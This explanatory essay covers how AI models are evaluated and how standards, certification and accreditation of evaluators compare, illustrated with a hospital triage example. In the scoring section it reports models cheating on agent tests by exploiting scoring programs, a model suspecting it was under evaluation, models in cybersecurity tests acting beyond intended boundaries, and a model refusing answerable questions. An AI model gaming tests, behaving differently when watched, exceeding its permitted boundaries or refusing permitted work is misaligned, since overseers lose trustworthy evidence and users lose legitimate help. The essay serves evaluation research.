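The computing budget can matter even more. OpenAI cites a UK AISI test in which models attacked a simulated network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have measured only what the models could do with that budget, and a well-funded attacker might pay for more.

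For models that carry out long tasks, the result also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness condensed earlier material to keep what was relevant. It now asks outside evaluators of its models' abilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own harness. When the ability is dangerous, this advice works against OpenAI's commercial interest, because bringing out more of the ability makes the model look riskier. In a comparison with a rival's model, however, it could favor OpenAI's model unless the rival can also recommend a set-up.

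### Scoring and debugging

Software can mark a multiple-choice answer by comparing it with a key. For open-ended answers, many evaluators use a second language model as a judge, with a detailed marking guide. The Network advises them to compare the judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample. If a model gives 170 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and the judge accepts all the right ones and a third of the wrong ones, the published score would be 90% instead of 85%, and readers could not detect the error from the summary statistics.

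Testers also choose how to score repeated attempts. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly each time, its average score on such questions is 50%. If one success in five attempts is enough, it scores about 97%. The average is the right measure for a pharmacist who asks a question once. Counting any success makes sense for hacking tests, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

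Before the full run, the institute tries the test on a few questions to find bugs. It keeps all inputs and outputs, and the exact versions of the model and test code, so that others can trace a strange result. The Network suggests using these exploratory questions to check that the scores roughly match published ones, in case a provider is running a degraded version of the model. Five questions are too few for this, and the tuning set would be a much better place to check. A model that normally gets 90% right will answer all five correctly 59% of the time, and a version that has fallen to 70% will still do so 17% of the time.

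Testers then read transcripts to see how the model got its score, because models sometimes cheat. According to NIST, CAISI built a tool to search the records of its own agent tests and found cases where the model cheated by finding the solution and others where it exploited the scoring program. NIST recommends reviewing transcripts, closing loopholes in the tasks and stating clearly in the prompt what the model may and may not do.

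How an evaluation treats cheating can change its result substantially. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers excluded the successes that came from cheating.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead to the removal of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these cases its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an evaluation, compared with none in the control cases. If a model suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the stakes are real. Testers cannot rule out this suspicion by reading the model's reasoning, because a model might recognise a test without writing that it has.

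### How much a score of 90% can tell

The model answers 180 of the institute's 200 final questions correctly, or 90%. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 200, this gives about 4 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 86% to 94%. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions.

This interval accounts only for sampling error, which arises because another 200 similar questions would have given a slightly different score. The formula assumes that the rest of the test is sound.

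Suppose a second team tests the same model without tuning its prompt. The model refuses 30 questions that it could answer, because it misclassifies them as requests for personal medical advice. It scores 150 out of 200, or 75%, with an interval of 69% to 81%. The whole interval lies below the first team's result. If the hospital would also use an untuned prompt, 75% better predicts what its pharmacists would experience. But it underestimates the model's ability by 15 points.

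A leaked test causes the opposite error. Suppose 100 of the 200 questions, with their answers, were in the model's training data. The model gets all of these right and answers 80 of the other 100 correctly. The total is still 180, but the score on unseen questions is 80%, which is outside the first interval of 86% to 94%. A larger test would not help, because with 20,000 questions, half of them leaked, the margin would shrink to less than half a percentage point around the same misleading 90%.

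Evaluators can check whether test questions have leaked by keeping some private and comparing a model's scores on the public and private questions. NIST has started a voluntary testing programme that uses this idea. It gives models "blind data" and will initially test image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Defense One, 2026). Private questions protect well against leaks, but outsiders have to trust that the evaluator's questions are fair.

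Comparing models needs similar care. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the Canadian innovation ministry's website, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The uncertainty interval for its score runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 may be no better. Even if the rival answered the same 83 correctly plus 4 more, two equally good models that differed on four questions would have all four favor the same model about one time in eight.

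Running each of 200 questions five times shows how much the model's answers vary, but the 1,000 answers are not 1,000 independent tests, because answers to the same question are related. In its report AI 800-3, NIST proposes statistical models that can separate differences between questions from variation between attempts, and demonstrates them on 22 AI models and three benchmarks.

Repeated runs also show whether a model's failures are predictable. One model might fail the same 20 questions every time, all about blood thinners, while another fails a different 20 in each run. Both would score 90%. The hospital could tell pharmacists not to use the first model for blood thinners, but it would have no such remedy for the second. The researchers at Princeton University therefore want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement rather than an optional setting. They found that accuracy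 rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly.

They would also have evaluators report how serious the failures are, as aviation engineers do. On a 200-question test, a model loses half a percentage point for missing a drug combination that makes a patient drowsy, and the same for missing one that stops the heart. Treating these errors as equal is perhaps the worst flaw of a simple accuracy score for a safety-critical use.

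### What the Network leaves out

The Network's guidance covers only automated tests of models, mostly tests of ability, because new evaluators will probably run these first. It excludes several kinds of work that the health service would also need.

| Left out | What it could tell the health service |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Whether users can trick the model into giving advice that its safeguards should block |
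| Tests of agents | Whether a version that can open records and change prescriptions makes mistakes over many steps |
| Expert assessment | Whether its work reaches a professional standard |
| Tests of propensities | How often it hides its uncertainty, even though it is able to admit it |
| Human uplift studies | Whether pharmacists catch more errors with it than without it |
| Interpretation of results | Whether 90% is good enough to justify a trial |

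The Swedish mammography trial measured something like uplift for radiologists, but it took years. An automated test takes days, so it is a natural first step. But a hospital that has only the 90% result still does not know whether its patients would be safer.

Other documents fill some of the gaps. NIST AI 800-2 also covers agents, and the Network plans to give them particular attention in its next guidance. Tests of agents need secure environments as well as good scoring, because models in two outside cybersecurity tests in July 2026 acted beyond the intended boundaries (OpenAI, 2026). In August, NIST published a draft framework, AI 200-2, for organisations that want to build their own tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026).

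Nobody can standardise the interpretation completely, because it depends on what the hospital does now. If its pharmacists already catch 98% of dangerous combinations, a model that catches 90% would be dangerous as a replacement. It could still help as a second check, provided that it catches some of the combinations the pharmacists miss and they don't become less careful.

### What evaluators should publish

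ISED recommends publishing as much as possible by default. For the pharmacy test, the report would include:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it is meant to represent
- what the test measured, how the institute scored it and how far humans checked the scores
- the exact model, prompt and settings
- the interval and the limits on what readers can conclude
- any relationship between the institute and the model's developer

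OpenAI would also include the budget, the harness, the checks for cheating and leaks, and how confirmed cases changed the score. If two teams reported 90% and 75% because only the first had tuned its prompt, a reader could use these details to see why the scores differed.

Some details are too dangerous to publish. A virology test may contain instructions that a criminal could use, and a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help others do the same. ISED suggests writing different reports for different readers. The public could see how the testers made and checked the questions, trusted government bodies could see more detail under controls, and the developer could see the weaknesses it has to fix.

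Publishing test questions allows others to repeat the test, but developers' software may then collect the questions as training data. ISED concludes that evaluators can substantially reduce this risk only by keeping a large proportion of the questions secret. NIST suggests that test designers could share solutions only on request, while evaluators share transcripts so that others can look for cheating. But a transcript normally contains the question, so an evaluator can't publish every transcript and keep the test secret. A reasonable compromise would be to publish transcripts for a sample of questions and then retire those questions.

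### What testers can see, and for how long

How well evaluators can follow any protocol depends on the access the developer gives them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They focus on dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons, where a test that misses something does the most harm.

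| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the reasoning | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see the probabilities behind the answers and some internal signals, and train the model further on their own data | Substantial, such as the developer's test methods | Large gains in ability |
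| AL3, white-box | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings in full | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

If a model refuses to answer a question about a virus, a tester who can only send prompts to the finished product cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Even at the first level, a developer can solve this by providing a version without safety training or by showing the model's reasoning.

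Grey-box access makes measurements more precise. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, a tester who asks once will probably mark it wrong. With access to the probabilities behind a multiple-choice answer, the tester can read the 40% directly. Further training can also bring out abilities that the model would not otherwise show. White-box access lets testers search for signs of deception inside the model. Charnock and colleagues also cite research in which altering a model's internals revealed abilities that prompting had missed.

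Developers have good reason to be cautious. Testers can work out a model's size and some of its design from the probabilities, a leaked record of successful attacks would help criminals, and supervising outsiders takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can keep the model on their own servers and let testers work through a controlled interface, and that other industries have long managed auditors' access to secrets. These measures address model theft fairly well but do less to prevent leaked knowledge, because testers remember what they learned and may later work for a competitor.

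Privacy also matters to evaluators, because a developer that can read their prompts can train its next model on the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people cannot fully trust an evaluation unless the evaluators have this protection. OpenAI has agreed to keep no data from some outside tests (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025).

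Time is often the tightest limit. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. Longer deadlines can delay a release, and the developer may change the model during the 20 days, so evaluators could end up testing a version that nobody will use.

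Haste and poor access are more likely to hide a danger than to exaggerate one. Some rushed tests do exaggerate, for example if nobody has time to notice that a model cheated, but testers who have a week and only prompts to work with will mostly fail to find things. A report that finds no dangerous ability should therefore state, next to that result, how much access and time the testers had.

### What developers offer and what evaluators ask for

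The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, described its members' practices in an August report. The report gives three reasons to use outsiders. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, apply their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks.

Only the second of these is a fully independent evaluation. An outsider who repeats the developer's test with the same prompts may find a programming error, but will reproduce any weakness in the test's design. An expert whom the company hires to help build its internal tests is closer to a first-party assessor. Confirmation can still be the better choice. OpenAI tested how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if criminals retrained it. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI had outside reviewers check its methods instead,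 and changed the final procedure after their comments.

Developers and evaluators largely agree on how to run a good test but disagree about who controls its conditions. OpenAI's playbook and the Network's guidance both call for a clear claim, strong elicitation when the claim is about ability, and checks for cheating.

**Access.** The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. In practice, the developer decides what is necessary. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators disclose the access they had and the terms they accepted. This modest request would let readers judge whether the evaluators had enough access.

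**Timing.** Under the Frontier Model Forum's guidance, developers bring in outsiders when they expect the most meaningful results. Until recently, this often meant testing the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that some of the most severe risks may arise much earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Testing a finished model also shows little about whether the company would notice and stop bad behaviour. Some developers have begun to respond. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving METR access like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, though Mowshowitz judged that these fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds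 Good Evaluators*, 2026).

**Publication.** The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything and treat all output from unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and several critical findings have appeared under this arrangement, including METR's and Apollo Research's. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to keep full editorial control.

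The evaluators have the stronger case. A developer needs a way to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, and it should have a chance to correct mistakes. But a right to approve the whole report also lets the developer delay or block a finding it dislikes, and outsiders would not know that the finding existed. A narrower contract could let the developer black out specific passages for stated reasons, and let the evaluator publish the rest and say how much is missing.

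**Influence.** Outside evaluators can follow every step of a protocol and still have no effect on a model's release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessments as a complement to the developer's own safety process and governance, which leaves the decision with the company. Under most of these arrangements, an evaluator who finds a serious flaw in a language model can only report it, whereas a notified body can refuse to certify software that reads mammograms.

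## Where do standards and independent evaluations compete?

A notified body can refuse to certify a product, but this protects patients only if its examination reveals the product's flaws. An outside evaluator may be better at finding flaws but cannot keep a product off the market. The two kinds of assessment compete because a hospital may have money for only one, lawmakers have to decide which evidence counts, and few people are qualified to judge a machine-learning system.

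### How they compare

| | Certification against a standard | Independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | Mostly the company's processes and records; for some products, also the design and test results | How one version of a model or system behaves |
| Speed | Years to write the standard, then often months to assess a product | Days or weeks, or longer if the evaluator must design new tests |
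| Depth | Good access to documents and staff, but often no new tests of the software | Many direct tests, but often little view of the training data or the company |
| Repeatability | Auditors check the same clauses, but use their own judgment | Good if the evaluator publishes the full protocol, otherwise poor |
| Openness | Usually a public certificate and a confidential report | Often a public score, but the questions may be secret and the developer may control publication |
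| Legal weight | Can give a presumption of conformity or access to a market | Usually none, unless a law, contract or regulator calls for the result |

Evaluations may have less of an advantage over standards in repeatability than they seem to, because rerunning the same questions doesn't guarantee the same results. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that the choice of scoring method changed the results more than the choice of prompts did. The rankings of models in the middle of the field were also unstable. Two evaluators could therefore put the same questions to the same two models and disagree about which is safer.

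Standards writers have a similar problem. The European Commission reviews harmonised standards against a checklist that calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. In February 2025, about a dozen officials applied it to all the draft standards for the AI Act and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. Under the checklist, standards should also set requirements for a product's design and properties, not for a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 can hardly meet that criterion because it is a standard for organisations.

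The main advantage of certification and approval comes from the law. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a study in which 43 of 903 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA, or 4.8%, were later recalled. The recalls show that authorised devices can still have faults, but also that regulators and makers have a way of dealing with them.

### Should evaluations lead because they are faster?

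The case for putting evaluations first has three premises:

1. Standards take years to write. EN 18286 took nearly three and a half years from the Commission's first request to legal effect, and the aviation standard has been in preparation since 2019.
2. Models change within weeks. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* notes that they now update weekly, so annual certificates quickly go stale.
3. Evidence about an old version says little about a new one.

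If all three are true, a regulator who waits for a standard will be regulating models that nobody uses any more. An evaluator can write a test within weeks of seeing a new ability, so evaluations should come before standards.

Some parts of a standard go out of date faster than others. A requirement to test each new version before release, keep the results and report serious incidents works for almost any kind of model, but a clause that names a particular benchmark may be useless within a year, once models score close to the maximum. The standard can therefore set out these duties and refer to a test that another group updates separately.

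That arrangement creates a problem in Europe, where the Commission reviews a standard before citing it. If an outside group could change the test afterwards, companies would be presumed to comply with the law on the basis of a test that no authority had checked. If the Commission had to review each change, much of the speed of outside updates would be lost. References to outside tests are easier to defend when the standard itself sets the requirements that any test must meet.

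Evaluations become outdated too, sometimes before they are finished. This can happen even if the model hasn't changed. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a prediction model that the US Veterans Health Administration used nationally. Over time, it produced more false positives, and its warnings became less likely to be right.

A single fast evaluation therefore has the same weakness as an annual certificate, and the remedy for both is to keep testing. ITU reports that some groups are experimenting with rolling audits and continuous red-teaming, but that organisations seldom share the data they produce. Evaluators should lead in finding new hazards, because a three-year delay would be too long. But a standard with legal force can require a company to test later versions of its system, which evaluators can't do.

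### Is evaluation too young to standardise?

A committee should know that a measurement is meaningful before standardising it, but much of the evidence on AI tests is discouraging. Besides the unstable rankings, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that giving a model access to search changes its output in ways that accuracy scores don't measure.

In medicine, few researchers have checked whether tests of language models predict what happens to patients. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review that found 4,609 peer-reviewed clinical studies of these models. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

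A weak test does more damage in a standard than in a research paper, because companies tune their products to pass it, buyers take a pass as proof of safety, and the committee may need years to replace it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "evaluation deception" for results that are valid for a narrow test but that people take as evidence of broader safety. If the narrow test were in a harmonised standard, misreading the results this way could have legal effect.

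Evaluation results are hard to compare across countries or industries when evaluators don't share methods and terms. ITU found that several laboratories had begun deeper safety evaluations, but that their protocols were rarely interoperable. The terms that standards bodies and other organisations use for risk, control and evidence also overlap only partly, and translating between them is slow and causes errors.

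Suppose two institutes each test a different medical chatbot on 1,000 questions. One counts any answer without a proper warning as harmful and reports a rate of 8%. The other counts only answers that could injure a patient and reports 2%. A hospital cannot tell from these rates which chatbot is safer, and running ten times as many questions would not help because the definitions would still differ. Agreeing on methods also helps a science mature, so a field that waits for maturity before agreeing may take much longer to get there.

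Both sides are right about different parts of a test. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* concludes that a benchmark's practical value depends less on the choice of benchmark than on whether the evaluator reports the details, calibrates them and matches them to the claim. A standard could require all three without prescribing any test questions. It could also require a maker to test its software on data from a hospital that supplied none of the training data, a requirement that doesn't depend on unsettled science. According to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, EU medical device rules still lack both specific guidance on this kind of external validation and a standard set of performance measures for AI.

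However, early standards that fix question sets and pass marks for general-purpose models would probably do the harm that critics fear. Even for narrower products, accuracy standards must make systems comparable and still suit different settings, as *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) points out. A hospital with a cardiologist on call and a remote clinic without one may both want to compare triage tools, but the same error could be far more dangerous in the clinic.

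Some of this work has started. As a near-term goal, ITU suggests combining existing terms in one open glossary that standards bodies would check. It also describes the Open Alignment Assurance Initiative, led by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The initiative aims to link laboratories under a common protocol so that a test in Nairobi counts for as much as one in New York. SC 42 is going further with document 42119-8 on benchmarking and red-teaming language models, edited by James Gealy of the non-profit SaferAI, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026).

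### Who may decide what risk is acceptable?

Better measurement would not settle how much harm to accept. In the AI Act, accuracy means how well a system does the job it was designed for, rather than one particular statistic. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains that providers must state accuracy for relevant groups as well as overall. Suppose a triage tool misses 2% of urgent patients overall but 5% of those over 80. A statistician can measure the difference but has no special authority to say whether it is tolerable.

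Hennessy and Mügge argue in *European standardization in flux* that how much bias may remain in a system is an ethical question, and that the technical expertise of standards bodies does not qualify them to answer it. Countries may also give different answers. ITU mentions that differing national risk thresholds can affect joint tests, such as one in which Japan and the UK examined whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English.

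Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how AI standards are drafted. The Ombudsman investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The group argued that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so the public should be able to see who drafts them and how. It said that a few large companies dominated the drafting of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, have consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working papers, and improve the balance of interests.

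The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. She found this hard to reconcile with recent court rulings.

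In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the work and check the result, but maintained that drafting is the job of private organisations. It argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. It also argued that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The campaigners had suggested holding the committees to the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude engineers who work for companies that make AI, and that the committees need their expertise.

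This last point is a good reason to let industry engineers take part, but not to hide where they work. JTC 21's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation.

The Commission answered the charge of corporate dominance by citing a 2025 questionnaire, which indicated that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The figure is hard to interpret because an independent might be a consultant with technology companies as clients, and the public cannot access the results. Headcount is also a poor measure of influence, since a large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for years. On the other hand, Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the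 working group responsible for risk and quality management, and the consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group. The charge of dominance is unproven, and the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to test.

In a letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled only on access to finished standards, not on access to minutes or lists of participants. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures,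 and made a series of suggestions.

The decision clears the Commission of poor administration, but it does not establish that a private committee should decide how much bias is acceptable. Although closer control by the Commission would make that choice more accountable, Hennessy and Mügge warn that it could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation. They report that the Commission has already intervened in the AI work to an exceptional degree, especially on fundamental rights. Part of their evidence comes from off-the-record interviews, which other researchers cannot check.

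Independent evaluators also have a legitimacy problem. A few organisations do much of the outside testing of the most advanced models, and some of their leading people come from the companies they test. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI, and the UK AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind to lead its research. Evaluators who share a background with developers may share their blind spots, and may find it awkward to criticise friends. Developers also decide which private evaluators get access to a model before release.

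Evaluators make value judgements as well as measuring risks. They decide what counts as a harmful answer when they write the marking guide, and which dangers get attention when they choose the tests. Their claim that they don't decide which risks society should accept is therefore only partly true, though they can also argue that few other people have the necessary skills and that they have published critical findings. Nobody holds a public enquiry on their choices, whereas anyone can comment on a draft harmonised standard, and governments and the European Parliament can formally object after the standard is cited. Government institutes at least answer to ministers, but private evaluators have no comparable procedure.

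Standards bodies therefore have the stronger claim to make such choices, even though their procedures are too closed. It would be better if a legislature or a regulator that the public can hold to account decided how much risk is acceptable, and standards bodies and evaluators worked out how to measure it.

### A triage tool with two results

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, 2026) notes that few assessment resources cover both how people build and use an AI system and what the system does. A hypothetical example shows what a hospital could conclude from both kinds of evidence.

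The hospital is considering a tool that reads patients' symptoms and vital signs on arrival and flags those who need urgent care. An auditor checks whether the maker controls its data, tests each version, monitors the tool after sale and handles complaints. Separately, an evaluator runs the tool on the records of 400 past patients who turned out to need urgent care. The tool passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is below 5%, a threshold agreed beforehand. If it misses 8 patients, its miss rate is 2% (interval about 1.0% to 3.9%) and it passes. If it misses 32, the rate is 8% (interval about 5.7% to 11.1%) and it fails.

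| | Passes the outside test | Fails the outside test |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the process audit** | A supervised trial with patients | No use with patients until the maker has repaired the tool and it has passed a new test |
| **Fails the process audit** | Running this version in the background, without staff acting on its output | Rejection |

If a careful company's tool passes the audit but misses too many sick people in the test, the certificate is no reason to use it. The audit is still useful, because the maker probably has the records to find out why the tool failed. It may discover, for example, that the training data included few patients with kidney disease. The evaluator should then test the repaired version on new cases, and the hospital should ask why the maker's own testing missed the problem.

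A tool can also pass the test when its maker has failed the audit. The test covers one version on past patients from one period, so the maker might still release an untested update or fail to notice that performance is getting worse. The hospital would be more tempted to accept these risks than a failed test, because the tool seems to work. It could let the tool run silently and compare its flags with what happened to the patients. To rely on the tool, the hospital would need the maker to correct the failings the auditor found, or would have to monitor the tool and control updates itself.

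When the tool fails both the audit and the test, the hospital has no basis for using it, though a later version could do better. Whatever the results, the audit is evidence about how the maker will treat future versions, and the test is evidence about the current one. A better test score therefore does not make up for a maker that ignores complaints, nor does better paperwork make up for patients the tool misses.

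Passing both does not prove that patients will be safer. Sebin and Karaman Sebin argue that a model's performance alone is not enough to infer safety, because harm also depends on whether staff notice, trust and check the output and on what the hospital can do about it. A correct recommendation can cause harm if it leads to more referrals than the staff can handle.

Suppose 200 people arrive each day and 20 need urgent care. Nurses now flag 18 of those 20, along with 20 others. The staff can see 40 flagged patients promptly, so all 18 get quick treatment. The new tool flags nearly all of the 20 urgent patients, but also a quarter of the other 180, for a total of about 65. If the staff can't tell which of them are urgent, only about 12 of the 20 urgent patients will be seen promptly. Urgent patients are therefore worse off with the tool, even though it misses 2% of them and the nurses missed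 10%. The evaluator could have measured the false alarms too, but how many are tolerable depends on how many doctors are on duty.

Human checking may not solve this. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which advice from a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians from following the biased advice.

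Errors in a model's output do not always reach patients. In 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final records. Yet a later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and no serious adverse events that the investigators attributed to the tool. An evaluator who saw only one of these results might have expected many injuries or missed how often the model gave dangerous advice, depending on which one they saw.

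*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* therefore calls for prospective or randomised studies that compare usual care with care from clinicians who use a model. The hospital could use the triage tool on randomly chosen days and compare urgent patients' waiting times, and the number who deteriorate while waiting, with those on other days. If the tool passed the audit and the test, the hospital would be justified in starting such a trial, with a stopping rule agreed in advance.

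## Who checks that an evaluator is competent and independent?

A hospital that has an audit and a test of its triage tool must still decide whether to trust them. The auditor may never have worked with machine learning, and the evaluator may be hoping for a job with the tool's maker. The hospital needs to know whether each assessor is competent and independent of the company it assesses, and whether the method measures what matters to patients.

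An assessor can be competent, independent or equipped with a valid test without being all three. A skilled, honest team can carefully run a test made of exam questions that reveals little about how an AI system would perform in a crowded emergency department. Another team can use an excellent test and then play down the worst result because it wants the maker to invite it back. Accreditation, the usual check on assessors, deals mainly with competence. Accreditors also look at impartiality, but clients still pay the assessor, and an accreditor cannot confirm that a method is valid if nobody has studied whether it is.

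### What accreditors ask of AI auditors

ISO/IEC 42006, which appeared in 2025, sets rules for the companies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from an Indian accreditation body, reproduces many of its clauses. Each auditor needs:

- a university education or equivalent training
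- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- at least ten days, or three full audits, of experience with management systems in the past five years

One year of experience with AI is not much for someone who has to judge how a company controls its training data. The standard partly compensates by requiring the team as a whole to know the client's kind of AI, its industry and the relevant law. Few people had audited an AI management system when the standard was published, so for up to two years after the year of publication, experienced auditors can use three information-security audits in place of the three AI audits otherwise expected of them.

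The standard has stricter rules on access. Before the audit, the client must say which records it will withhold, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides it cannot audit adequately without them, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. An independent evaluator that lacks the records it needs can usually only report that its access was poor.

Accreditors check whether certifiers follow these rules. On 17 November 2025, BSI (2025) announced that it was the first company the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) had accredited to certify AI management systems. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) carried UKAS's notice on 27 January 2026, which probably explains why CEPA dates the accreditation to January. During its 2025 pilot, UKAS reported that seven certifiers were close to completing accreditation and 12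 more were applying. It also reported that its staff were watching audits in the UK, the United States, China and India. One of the seven, ISOQAR, had its accreditation by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026).

According to UKAS, accreditation confirms that a certifier has the competence, impartiality and consistent approach needed to audit how companies manage AI. It does not show that a certifier such as BSI could measure an AI triage tool's miss rate. To prevent a similar confusion among certifiers' clients, ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the company to label its products.

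### Accrediting laboratories that test models

Teams that test models have more in common with testing laboratories than with auditors. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to validate the methods they develop themselves, and accreditors recognise a laboratory only for particular tests. An accreditor could therefore approve an institute to measure how often chatbots give harmful dosing advice, without judging whether it can test their hacking skills.

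Proficiency testing, governed by ISO/IEC 17043, would add a check on the laboratory's results. Forensic laboratories already use it, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for AI evaluators. Where possible, the organiser would hide the test cases among an evaluator's routine work to see whether the evaluator is as careful when it does not know it is being tested.

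Suppose an organiser builds a chatbot that gives harmful answers to 6% of a large pool of dosing questions. It sends the chatbot to ten laboratories, each with 500 questions drawn at random from the pool. Because the samples differ by chance, most laboratories should report between about 4% and 8%. A laboratory that reports 1% has found 5 harmful answers when it should have found about 30, and it would have to find out why. The language model it uses to mark the chatbot's answers may be accepting wrong doses.

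But ten laboratories can agree and still all produce misleading results. If nurses on a ward ask much messier questions than those in the pool, close agreement shows only that the laboratories can apply the same method. Kalkar and colleagues make this distinction and describe how other fields check the methods themselves. In forensic science, reviewers have examined the evidence for whole techniques. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for licence applicants covers comparing computer models of reactor accidents with experimental data. The equivalent for a triage tool would be to compare its test score with patients' later outcomes, which takes much longer than running the test.

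Until someone does that work, Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question. They would also count "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. Without that option, a company could get a clean report by withholding records that might reveal a problem.

### What is missing for people who test models

According to Kalkar and colleagues, neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist. The field lacks curricula, credentials, professional codes of conduct and an agreed process for validating methods. People who audit management systems are now a partial exception. PECB (2026), which trains and certifies professionals, announced that on 18 August 2026 UKAS accredited its certificates for people who implement or audit ISO/IEC 42001. But a person can earn one of these certificates without knowing how to elicit a model's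 full abilities or spot cheating in a transcript.

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* cites Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, as saying that clients can't tell which providers can do the work. Fathom campaigns for licensed verification organisations, and Brown's firm would presumably benefit if buyers could recognise qualified assessors. The complaint is still easy to believe, since a hospital, for example, has no register of model testers to consult.

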